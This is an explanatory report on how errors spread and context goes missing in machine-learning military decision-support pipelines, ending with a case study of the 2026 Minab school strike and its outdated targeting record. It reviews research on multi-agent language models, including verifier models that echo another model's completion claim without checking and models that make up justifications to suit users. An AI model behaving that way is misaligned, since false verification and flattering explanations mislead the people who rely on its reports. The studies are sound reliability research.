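# Error propagation and context failures in machine-learning decision support for military use

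## How military decision-support software is built, and two ways it goes wrong

Military decision-support software analyses information and offers findings, rankings or plans to a person, who then decides. Such software dates from the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules and decision trees by hand. Newer versions use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to many examples and the model scores new inputs by how closely they match those examples. Hand-written rules give the same answer to the same input every time, and a specialist can read them. A learned model may lack both advantages, but it can handle problems too messy for hand-written rules.

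*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how armed forces now use decision-support software to recognise tanks or soldiers in live video, translate and summarise intercepted speech, merge many sensor feeds into one picture, rank candidate plans, and nominate people or buildings as targets. Some products do one narrow job, such as working out what a sniper at a given spot could see, while others cover much of a headquarters' work. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence feeds for US targeting and command. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017.

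There is a humanitarian case for these tools as well as a military one. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists better, faster and more consistent decisions as the benefits that armed forces expect. The law of war also requires commanders to weigh information from all available sources before an attack, so a tool that finds more of it could spare civilians.

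### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these weapons with decision-support systems across a targeting cycle of four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. (The military term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike is the "kill chain".) Decision support can be used in all four phases, while autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase. However, Blanchard and Bruun think the use of decision support for setting goals is still largely an aspiration.

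The two also differ in how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon whose software labels a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same label from a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore what it shows them. Wood and colleagues draw a related contrast between weapons of limited autonomy, where the worry is mostly reliability, and decision support, where the display's influence on its reader is a further worry.

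Changing a setting can turn a decision-support system into an autonomous one. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

### One item of data, from sensor to damage report

A pipeline is a series of steps, some done by machines and some by people, in which each step works on the output of the one before. Few outsiders know in detail how fielded pipelines work. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) surveyed products without exact information about their inner workings, and Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate for the more secret systems. The pipeline described here is a simplified composite. It processes an invented drone photograph of a truck beside a warehouse, with long tubes on the truck's bed.

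The photograph comes with a time and a location. It doesn't show anything outside the frame or under a roof, so an empty patch of image doesn't prove that nobody was there. The location is only approximate. Early in the Iraq War, US forces often used strike coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Holland Michel cites. The software also retrieves an archive record, written by an analyst some years ago, that lists the warehouse as an enemy brigade's supply store. Stale values look the same as current ones. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), which deals with commercial systems, describes how a failed data job leaves stale values that feed into predictions and then into decisions.

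Next, a vision model draws a box around the truck and attaches scores: 0.71 for "rocket launcher", 0.24 for "flatbed with cargo", and the rest spread over other labels. The 0.71 reflects how well the image matches patterns in earlier data, not the chance that a launcher is there. Holland Michel calls such a score an imperfect measure of what is true in the given case. If the detector passes on only its top label and score, its output no longer shows that the vehicle could be a cargo truck.

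The next step, fusion, combines the detection with other sources. Palantir markets a platform called MetaConstellation that draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts. The invented case has three sources: the photograph, the archive record and a mobile phone that intelligence staff have linked to the brigade. Each source has its own inaccuracies, and combining them can increase the total uncertainty even when they seem to corroborate each other. Worse, staff may have linked the phone to the brigade only because its owner visits the warehouse, which the archive lists as the brigade's. In that case, the record and the phone are one source counted twice. This is a shared-cause error, a mistake that several steps or reviewers make together because they rely on the same faulty source. Information about which source depended on which is easily lost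 in the fused result.

Classification turns the fused score into a category. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual decision rule as $d = 1$ if and only if $\hat{y} \geq \bar{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.75, a truck that scores 0.78 and one that scores 0.99 are both labelled "hostile launcher", and they are indistinguishable from then on unless the software keeps the score with the label. The wording of the output also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one that shows the evidence behind the figure by reporting that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators.

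The launcher then joins a ranked list, perhaps in sixth place. The next stage often receives the rank without the reasons for it. Candidates too far down the list for anyone to scroll to often go no further, so prioritisation shapes what a user looks at, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. Planning software then drafts a course of action for the launcher, which is a candidate plan to put to a commander, with a specific aircraft, bomb and time. The draft reflects only the goals and limits that someone entered.

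A person then reviews the plan. Holland Michel describes systems that would detect a target, estimate its role, simulate several attacks and pick one, but show the reviewer only a single recommendation. The reviewer can approve or reject it, so the only decision left is whether to trust the system. Some forces add target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. In the invented case, vetting helps much more if the vetters go back to the photograph than if they look up the warehouse in the same archive. The display itself can also mislead. Confusing interface design contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, in 1988.

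Information can still be lost after approval. When US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, operators had not loaded the list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's system. According to Holland Michel, who draws on the redacted public version of US Central Command's investigation, this contributed to the crew mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound.

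The last step is damage assessment. A new photograph shows a burnt-out truck, and an analyst records that the strike achieved its objective. The photograph would look much the same if the tubes had been water pipes. If "launcher destroyed at warehouse" is then added to the archive, the pipeline's output becomes one of its inputs, and the next item from that address will look more suspicious.

### Error propagation

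Suppose the objects were actually water pipes on their way to a well. The vision model's only mistake was to mislabel them, and every later step responded reasonably to that label. Error propagation occurs when a mistake passes from one step of a pipeline to later steps, which may correct it, keep it or make it worse.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long data analyses, counts a bad result as a cascade error only if the step that produced it used an earlier faulty result, made no new mistake of its own, and would probably have come out right, or close to right, with the fault corrected. The truck example meets this definition because changing "launcher" to "cargo" removes the strike plan. Military writers use a similar term. Holland Michel warns that in fast and tightly linked kill chains, a seemingly harmless failure can become a "cascading error" that persists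 through all the later functions.

How long an error lasts depends on whether new data replace it. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models automated vehicles, in which an error in one module immediately raises the error rate in the next. The effect then fades exponentially because the car keeps taking in new sensor readings that correct or override the old ones. An error in an archive entry keeps its full effect until somebody updates the entry.

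Not every linked system amplifies its errors. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), about robots that assess the wounded using the outputs of several other models, warns that a small inaccuracy in one input could grow into a large one in the final output, but its experiments showed no such effect. The size of the danger depends on error rates and on how independently the steps fail. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), on software for defence against drones, describes a separate problem, "cumulative causality", in which investigators cannot establish where an error began or which action led to which later error.

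### Context failure

A context failure is an output that follows correctly from a system's inputs and rules but is wrong for the actual situation. For example, a route planner is used to find the fastest road for an ammunition convoy. Using an accurate map and current traffic data, it returns a road through a river town. But that morning the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that closes the town to armed vehicles. The planner has no field for ceasefires, so it returns a route that would violate this one.

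Holland Michel gives examples closer to the use of force. A target detector may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds or surrender) and whom it would be illegal to kill. A planning tool may put speed above everything else, as its users configured it to, where civilians are present and their safety should have come first.

A context failure differs from ordinary misclassification, in which the label is false of the object. A sharper photograph would have shown that the water pipes were water pipes, but it would only confirm that the surrendering soldier is a soldier. A context failure also differs from invention by a large language model, which is software that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing. Such models can produce false statements that sound confident. Probasco and colleagues note that these models can also make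 up justifications that suit the user's expectations, and the research they cite found that such unfaithful explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who checks the text against its sources may catch an invented fact, because it does not follow from the inputs, but the same check would find nothing wrong with the convoy's route.

Context failures are harder to separate from error propagation. If the brigade left the warehouse two years ago and a furniture maker moved in, the archive record is a faulty input that later steps carried forward, but it also correctly describes a situation that no longer exists. Outdated records fit both categories, so it seems more useful to ask what would repair the output. Sometimes correcting a value already in the system is enough, but the convoy's planner would have to take into account a consideration that it has no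 way to represent.

### Why war is hard for learned systems

Most published performance figures come from tactical evaluation, which measures how well a system does its immediate task, for example its detection accuracy or planning speed. In a 2003 experiment cited by Holland Michel, a planning tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. The time saved does not show whether the plans would have harmed civilians or widened a conflict. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* argues that an accuracy rate matters only if people can trust it, and recommends that developers register their research design in advance so that nobody can adjust the analysis until it produces a good number.

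Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask three questions about any decision-support system. How clear is the scope of what it should and should not do? Do the training data support its conclusions? What can the human and the machine do as a team in the given setting?

Scope matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Users do not always notice when a model becomes less accurate. Products with language models are harder to keep within scope, because when a chatbot can identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to a drone, people are tempted to try it on tasks that nobody has tested.

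The data are the harder problem. Weather forecasters have huge quantities of measurements and well-understood physics, yet they can forecast reliably only a week or so ahead. Someone who wants to predict uprisings has a few hundred cases at most, and the developers of the casualty-triage system had no usable data for machine learning. Simulation can supply data on missiles and ships, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test, but it is much less useful for human behaviour. Opponents also keep examples scarce by hiding their rarest and most valuable equipment, and make existing examples obsolete by broadcasting fake signals or changing their habits. In its summary of a later report on the same framework, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable where data are this scarce.

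The best-known human risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Probasco and colleagues add an organisational version, in which commanders come under pressure to make more decisions with fewer people once software saves time and staff, whether or not the quality of the output justifies it.

Regularly comparing outputs with what turned out to be true could in principle correct these problems, but such comparisons appear to be rare. Probasco and colleagues cite a literature review, which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. The finding concerns models and does not count unexamined strikes, but it means that commanders plan with tools whose record against real events is mostly unknown.

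## How errors add up across a pipeline: a worked example

A pipeline can consist of good stages and still deliver many wrong items. Suppose that five stages handle each item in turn (say detection, fusion, classification, ranking and planning) and that each gets 95% of items right. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and none describes a real military system. Suppose also that the stages err independently, so that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The share of items that come through without any error is then

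$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

or about 77%, and the other 23% carry at least one mistake. A test of any single stage would still report 95%. Ten stages of the same quality would leave only 60% of items free of error.

### Stages that repair errors

That sum treats every mistake as permanent, but a stage sometimes corrects what it receives. For example, fusion might add a radar track that shows a supposed launcher moving faster than any launcher can. Let $e_k$ be the share of items that are wrong after stage $k$, $n$ the chance that a stage spoils a correct item, and $c$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Then

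$$e_k = e_{k-1}(1-c) + (1-e_{k-1})n$$

The $(1-c)$ term is the share of items that arrived wrong and stayed wrong, and the $n$ term is the share that arrived right and went wrong at this stage. If $n = 0.05$, $c = 0.3$ and there are no errors at the start, 5% of items are wrong after one stage. After two stages, $0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0825$, or 8.25%, are wrong.

| After stage | Wrong items, no repair | Wrong items, with repair |
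|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 12.6% |

A long enough chain spoils nearly everything without repair, but with repair the error levels off at $n/(n+c)$, here 14.3%, because at that point each stage repairs as many items as it spoils. Doubling $c$ to 0.6 would reduce the error after five stages to 7.7%, and halving $n$ would reduce it to 6.6%. In this example, making stages better at repairing earlier errors helps about as much as making them more accurate.

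If $c$ stays at 0.3 however old an error is, only $0.7^4$, or 24%, of errors from the first stage survive the four later stages, while all errors from the last stage remain. The earliest errors would then be the least dangerous. That assumption is doubtful, because once a detection has become a rank and the rank has become a plan, a later stage may have nothing left to check the detection against.

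### Reviewers who share a source

Adding reviewers can catch more errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 sites, 20 of which are out of date. Three people review every site, each misses 20% of the outdated ones, and a site goes forward only if nobody objects. If the reviewers err independently, all three miss the same outdated site with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. On average, $20 \times 0.008 = 0.16$ outdated sites get through per batch, or about one site for every six batches of this size.

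Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared source, such as an archive that all three consult. Each reviewer still misses 20%, so testing them individually would give the same scores as before. But all three now miss the same 10% of outdated sites because of the archive, so $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ sites get through. Misses that coincide by chance add another 0.02. The total is more than 12 times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding reviewers who use the same archive could remove only part of that 0.02. Reliability engineers call the shared portion of failures the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Even a beta factor of 0.1 would let through about 0.5 sites, three times the independent figure.

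Giving one reviewer a different source helps more than adding reviewers. If one of the three reviewers worked from fresh imagery and erred independently of the other two, about 0.4 outdated sites would get through. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend this kind of redundancy for AI systems but don't test it. They suggest using independent mechanisms to cross-check a conclusion, which reduces reliance on any single data source. The calculation here leaves out false alarms (sound sites that reviewers reject), and its result rises with the base rate, which is 20 outdated sites in 1,000 in this example.

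The available measurements of shared error mostly come from language models that answer questions or grade answers, so they say little about how large the beta factor is among military analysts. They do show that independence is a poor default assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this effective number is

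$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation. With $\rho = 0.21$ the value can never exceed 4.8, however many judges join the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts nine judges at between 2.0 and 2.4 effective votes.

Better models don't obviously solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Correlated errors make a majority vote less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

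Unanimous votes can be wrong more often than average. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voters who each err 20% of the time, except that in one case out of ten a shared failure raises everyone's error rate to 80% or 90%. The majority is wrong in roughly 12% of cases either way, but unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time if the shared failure raises the error rate to 80%, and 24% of the time if it raises it to 90%. In the 90% setting, checking the closest votes leaves slightly more errors than checking the same number at random, because the worst mistakes are among the unanimous votes. A headquarters that sends only disputed targets for a second look would have the same problem if its analysts shared a faulty source.

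Two experiments introduce the shared fault on purpose. In simulations for *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a task went ahead if two of three reviewers approved it. The panel failed on 0.7% of unsafe tasks under normal conditions and on 96.7% when a retrieval fault affected all the reviewers. Much of that increase follows from the simulation's design, in which the fault made individual reviewers fail 87% of the time.

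In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of actual language models, arranged in six workflows, on questions that required facts from several documents. Planting a false statement in the input shared by all the agents cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in only one agent's input cut it by about 2 to 4 points. Part of the difference may arise simply because more agents read the false text. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained one.

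### Stale records and repeated labels

An outdated record is a good candidate for a shared source of error because ordinary data checks don't catch it. A format check tests whether the coordinates fall within a valid range, the category is on the permitted list and the date field holds a date. The archive entry for the brigade's warehouse would still pass after the brigade had left, because the record would not have changed. The outdated entry resembles a kind of hardware fault described in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025), which doesn't crash the machine as some faults do but silently alters stored values that later steps use.

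Checks on the plan itself have the same gap. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a standard record of the grounds for an AI agent's commitments, illustrates it with an invented flood rescue. A planner suggests sending a boat by a northern route. The validator accepts the plan because the boat exists and has enough room, the plan states a destination and a deadline, and the route is in a form the software can use. But the plan lacks a current observation of the route, so *TRACE* suggests sending a survey drone first. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logging systems also leave this gap, because they save enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the right data was available at the time.

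The outdated label can look better supported each time a later document repeats it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a site is military before anyone reports on it, and that a report calling it military is four times as likely if the site is military as if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 4. One report multiplies them by four, to even odds, or 50%. If an analyst treats a second and a third report as independent, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both later reports copied the first, they add no evidence and the probability is still 50%.

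AI reviewers sometimes just repeat the claim they are supposed to check. *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams in which one model does the work and another verifies it. Among 384 cases in which the verifier wrongly accepted the work, one recurring pattern was the "echo verdict", in which the verifier repeats the first model's claim that the task is complete without checking the work against the requirements. When verifiers gave a verdict, their false-accept rate was 49.4%. The rate falls to 22.3% if runs with no verdict are counted as non-approvals. In a military pipeline, an echo verdict would mark an old label as verified when nobody had checked it.

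### Experiments on cascading errors

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repair and damage at each stage. Chains of three language models answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations and compared every stage's answer with the correct one.

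Planner error rates ranged from under 1% for Gemini on programming to 40% for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Later stages repaired between 1.3% and 10% of answers, depending on the model and its role, and changed between 0.25% and 1.9% from right to wrong. These rates appear to be shares of all answers, whereas $c$ is a share of the wrong ones, so they can't be used directly in the repair formula. If a planner gets 20% of questions wrong and the executor repairs the answers to 10% of all questions, $c$ is 0.5.

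Barrak concludes that most lasting failures begin with the planner. The scoring rule makes this conclusion more likely because it attributes the failure to the planner whenever all three stages answer wrongly, even if the question was so hard that the executor would have failed on its own. *LongDS-Bench* avoids this problem by defining a cascade error more strictly.

The programming results also show damage at the last stage. Gemini alone scored 99.2%. A plain chain of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o scored 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone, while every plain chain that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%. A weak final stage apparently overwrote good answers, which corresponds to a high $n$ at the last step of the formula rather than an early error that spread. With structured handoffs, in which each stage passes on validated output in a fixed format, the Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o chain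 also reached 99.2%. Across the study, structured handoffs cost about two to three times as much as a single model.

The clearest numbers on errors that start early come from Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*. They planted 346 false figures just after the first agent in a four-agent chain that wrote reports on company accounts. The first agent extracted figures from official filings, the second computed changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it for internal consistency without access to the filings. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. An automatic comparison with the correct values at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while the same comparison after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The difference is partly due to the design, because the end check could flag a false figure but no agent remained to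 correct it.

The checks also caught fewer false figures as the figures changed form. The comparison flagged 75.4% of them at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. By the third, many had become part of a story, such as one about rising costs. This is evidence against a constant $c$. An early error may go through more checks than a late one, but the checks after the first few steps may be nearly useless.

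Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates and predict that 10.6% of the errors should survive, but they measured 16.2%. They attribute the gap to number formats that the comparison failed to match, but their data also suggest that the checks tended to miss the same errors. Independent checks with those miss rates would together have flagged about 89% of the false figures, but these flagged 76.9%, barely more than the first check caught alone. Different models also missed the same figures when asked to spot false ones without the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 45 misses in common, when about 23 would be expected if their misses were independent.

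An automated grader that scored only internal consistency gave the unchecked reports 4.16 out of 5 and the reports checked at every handoff 3.93. The checked reports had the fewest false figures but scored lower, mainly because removing a false figure sometimes left a gap in the text.

Errors also build up when a single agent works from its own earlier results. *LongDS-Bench* gave five models 68 data-analysis tasks, each with about 33 successive requests. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task, and cascade errors were the largest class of failure. Later requests also tended to be harder, so propagation does not explain the whole decline. The researchers also tested wiping the agent's working environment partway through, forcing it to rebuild its results. This helped slightly where accuracy had been low or moderate but did considerable harm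 where it had been high, because the wipe also destroyed correct work. A headquarters that goes back to the raw imagery for every target would presumably face a similar trade-off.

These rates depend on how researchers count an error. In an experiment with three travel-planning agents, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an automated judge had scored an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own mistake. Counting errors this way would make them seem to spread even when the next stage had caught them.

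### Where the model fails

Errors can cancel each other out. If a faulty map puts a building 100 metres too far east and a conversion error then moves it 100 metres west, the final coordinates are right even though two stages failed. In Singh and Pawar's chain, 26.6% of the planted figures were corrected even though nothing had checked them. The share of planted figures still present fell from 92% to 66% when the third agent turned the analysis into a short narrative, probably in part because it left some figures out. Under the formula, an omission would count as a repair, but a summary that drops a false sighting may just as easily drop the note that a school stands next door.

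The formula also treats all errors as equal, although a wrong vehicle type and a wrong building have very different consequences. More elaborate models also have trouble predicting the size of effects. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responds to a faulty input and combined the measurements along the workflow. Their predictions ranked the conditions well (the rank correlation with observed effects was about 0.84), but across ten subject areas a correct ranking did not guarantee the right magnitudes. Such models are more useful for finding the more fragile of two designs than for predicting how many items will be wrong.

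The larger obstacle in war is that hardly anyone knows $n$ or $c$. All of these experiments relied on known right answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that AI agents do well at programming partly because errors there surface quickly. They add that long-range planning has no ground truth to check against, and early errors compound over every later step. Solozobov observes that even in fraud detection and similar work, the correct answer may arrive months late or never. A strike may also burn the physical evidence needed to establish the correct answer.

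If $n$ is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.10, and $c$ between 0 and 0.5, the error after five stages could be anywhere from 4% to 41%. Armed forces could narrow that range by planting known errors in exercises, as Singh and Pawar did in company accounts, but only for the kinds of error they thought to plant.

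## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US targeting database still listed it as an IRGC naval facility about ten years after a fence had separated it from the base.

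The missiles were Tomahawks, and the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them, as Just Security points out. They seem to have hit where officers aimed them, so the mistake was in the choice of target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the neighbouring compound besides the one on the school. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact.

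The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so almost everything known about the internal process comes from officials who spoke anonymously to a few news organisations. The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings on 11 March. The Los Angeles Times ran two long Bloomberg accounts, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* in September. CNN reported on 7 July that commanders had set aside warnings about old data, and Cohen added more later that month in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Many other articles repeat these accounts, so how often a detail appears is a poor guide to how well supported it is. The anonymous officials may also want to protect their own offices, since intelligence agencies, commanders and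 contractors each have some reason to place the fault elsewhere.

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. Cohen writes that Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) put the toll at 165 civilians or more in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, then more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children.

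### How the site changed

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images, in the September Los Angeles Times article, found that builders had apparently finished the new walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and playground markings. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

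Officials disagree about whether the rest of the compound was still in military use. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, said in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Minab's mayor said that the military had moved out about 15 years earlier. An active base next door wouldn't have made the school a military target, but it could have made the old label harder to doubt. Phones, vehicles and radio traffic at the base would have continued to appear at nearly the same location as the school, and a system that fuses sources by location might have counted them as evidence for the label.

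Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new photographs with old ones. This seems right about the fence, which matters only to someone who knows it is new, but less convincing about the playground. Although military bases have football pitches too, a pitch together with assembly rows, play markings and a separate entrance ought to have made reviewers doubtful even from a single image.

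According to Bloomberg, the New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery nobody had updated in seven years. That would date it to about 2019, after the walls, entrances and play markings had appeared. If the figure is right, the officials may have had pictures of a school in a file that called it a naval facility. In that case, new photographs would have added little, and someone needed to look at the existing ones without assuming the label was correct.

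### The remark of 2019

In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the June Los Angeles Times article, the tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop strike targets, and the information never reached commanders. At least two of the systems staff use to annotate imagery have historically lacked that link, and people familiar with them said the problem continues.

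It is unclear how explicit the remarks were. Bloomberg mostly describes them as remarks about changes to the site. The New York Times reported that an analyst noticed several years ago that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. The two accounts probably describe the same episode, but they suggest different failures. Someone who later read a note about a new wall would have to infer that the building's use had changed, whereas a note that the building was a school should have been enough to remove it from the list, if anyone with the power to change the list had read it.

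So almost seven years before the strike, at least one person, and perhaps two, had the information needed to prevent it. They had no way to get it into the record, or possibly had a way but no obligation to use it. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asks what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for staff to review the target afterwards (Kaine, 2026).

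Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database. Kaine describes this as the school being repeatedly revalidated as a legitimate target. It would help a great deal to know what those reviews consisted of. If the reviewers mainly reread the existing record, they made a shared-cause error, like the reviewers in the worked example who all consulted one archive, and neither more reviewers nor a link between the two systems would have helped much. If they looked at images and saw a school but had no easy way to change the entry, their judgement was sound and the fault lay in the handover, which better training for reviewers would not fix.

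### MIDB and MARS

The official targeting database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Pentagon created it in the 1980s, and it often relies on manual updates. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the database, but according to Newswav, military agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence behind the numbers. This division can leave an entry that no one feels responsible for, though no published account establishes that this happened at Minab.

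The June Los Angeles Times article quotes a non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April 2026, after the strike. The doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source on foreign installations and forces. It also makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the sites that forces must not attack. That second role makes checking a proposed target against the no-strike list a weaker safeguard. If both lists draw on the same database, a school filed as a naval facility would probably be missing from the no-strike list for the same reason that it was on the target list.

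The Pentagon already knew about these problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) is meant to replace MIDB and automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule, and authoritative targeting data still comes from MIDB.

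MARS might not have prevented the strike by itself, even if it had arrived on time. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which paraphrases CNN's July report, reports that both databases indicated that information needed an update before use. If that is accurate, the newer system also contained records that nobody had updated. Automation could have helped by bringing in the analyst's remark, but only if somebody had connected the tool that held it.

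The Pentagon had dealt with outdated targeting data before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence agencies began a similar effort for several thousand targets there, using new satellite imagery and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year. In both cases the work began only once a conflict seemed likely, even though the database's records are constantly going out of date.

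An official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* explains why target entries become outdated. Specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but nobody may look at it again until someone considers a strike. Most scrutiny therefore happens at the start, when the label may well be true.

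### The warnings that commanders set aside

During preparations for the war, analysts tried to update thousands of Iranian records but did not finish. They prioritised mobile targets and higher-threat sites and left fixed sites for later, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's report. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the IRGC facility beside the school, was more than ten years old.

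Ranking records by how fast their locations go out of date puts buildings last and doesn't account for who might be inside them. This order makes sense if the aim is to hit what one shoots at, because a missile launcher may move overnight, making yesterday's location useless, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change completely while its coordinates stay correct for decades.

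CNN's sources said that the target-development platform had built-in alerts, which flagged the old records as needing re-verification. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. Harici adds that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, so the bypass required a decision by someone with authority.

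The number of records that carried such a warning is unknown. If much of the opening list was a decade old, the alert presumably appeared on a large share of it and did not single out the school. A commander who took every alert seriously would have had to postpone many strikes or find many more analysts, which helps explain the choice but doesn't make it a good one. Staff could still have used the age warning to help sort the records by combining it with a second fact, such as buildings near the edge of a compound or an entrance on a public street. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did this.

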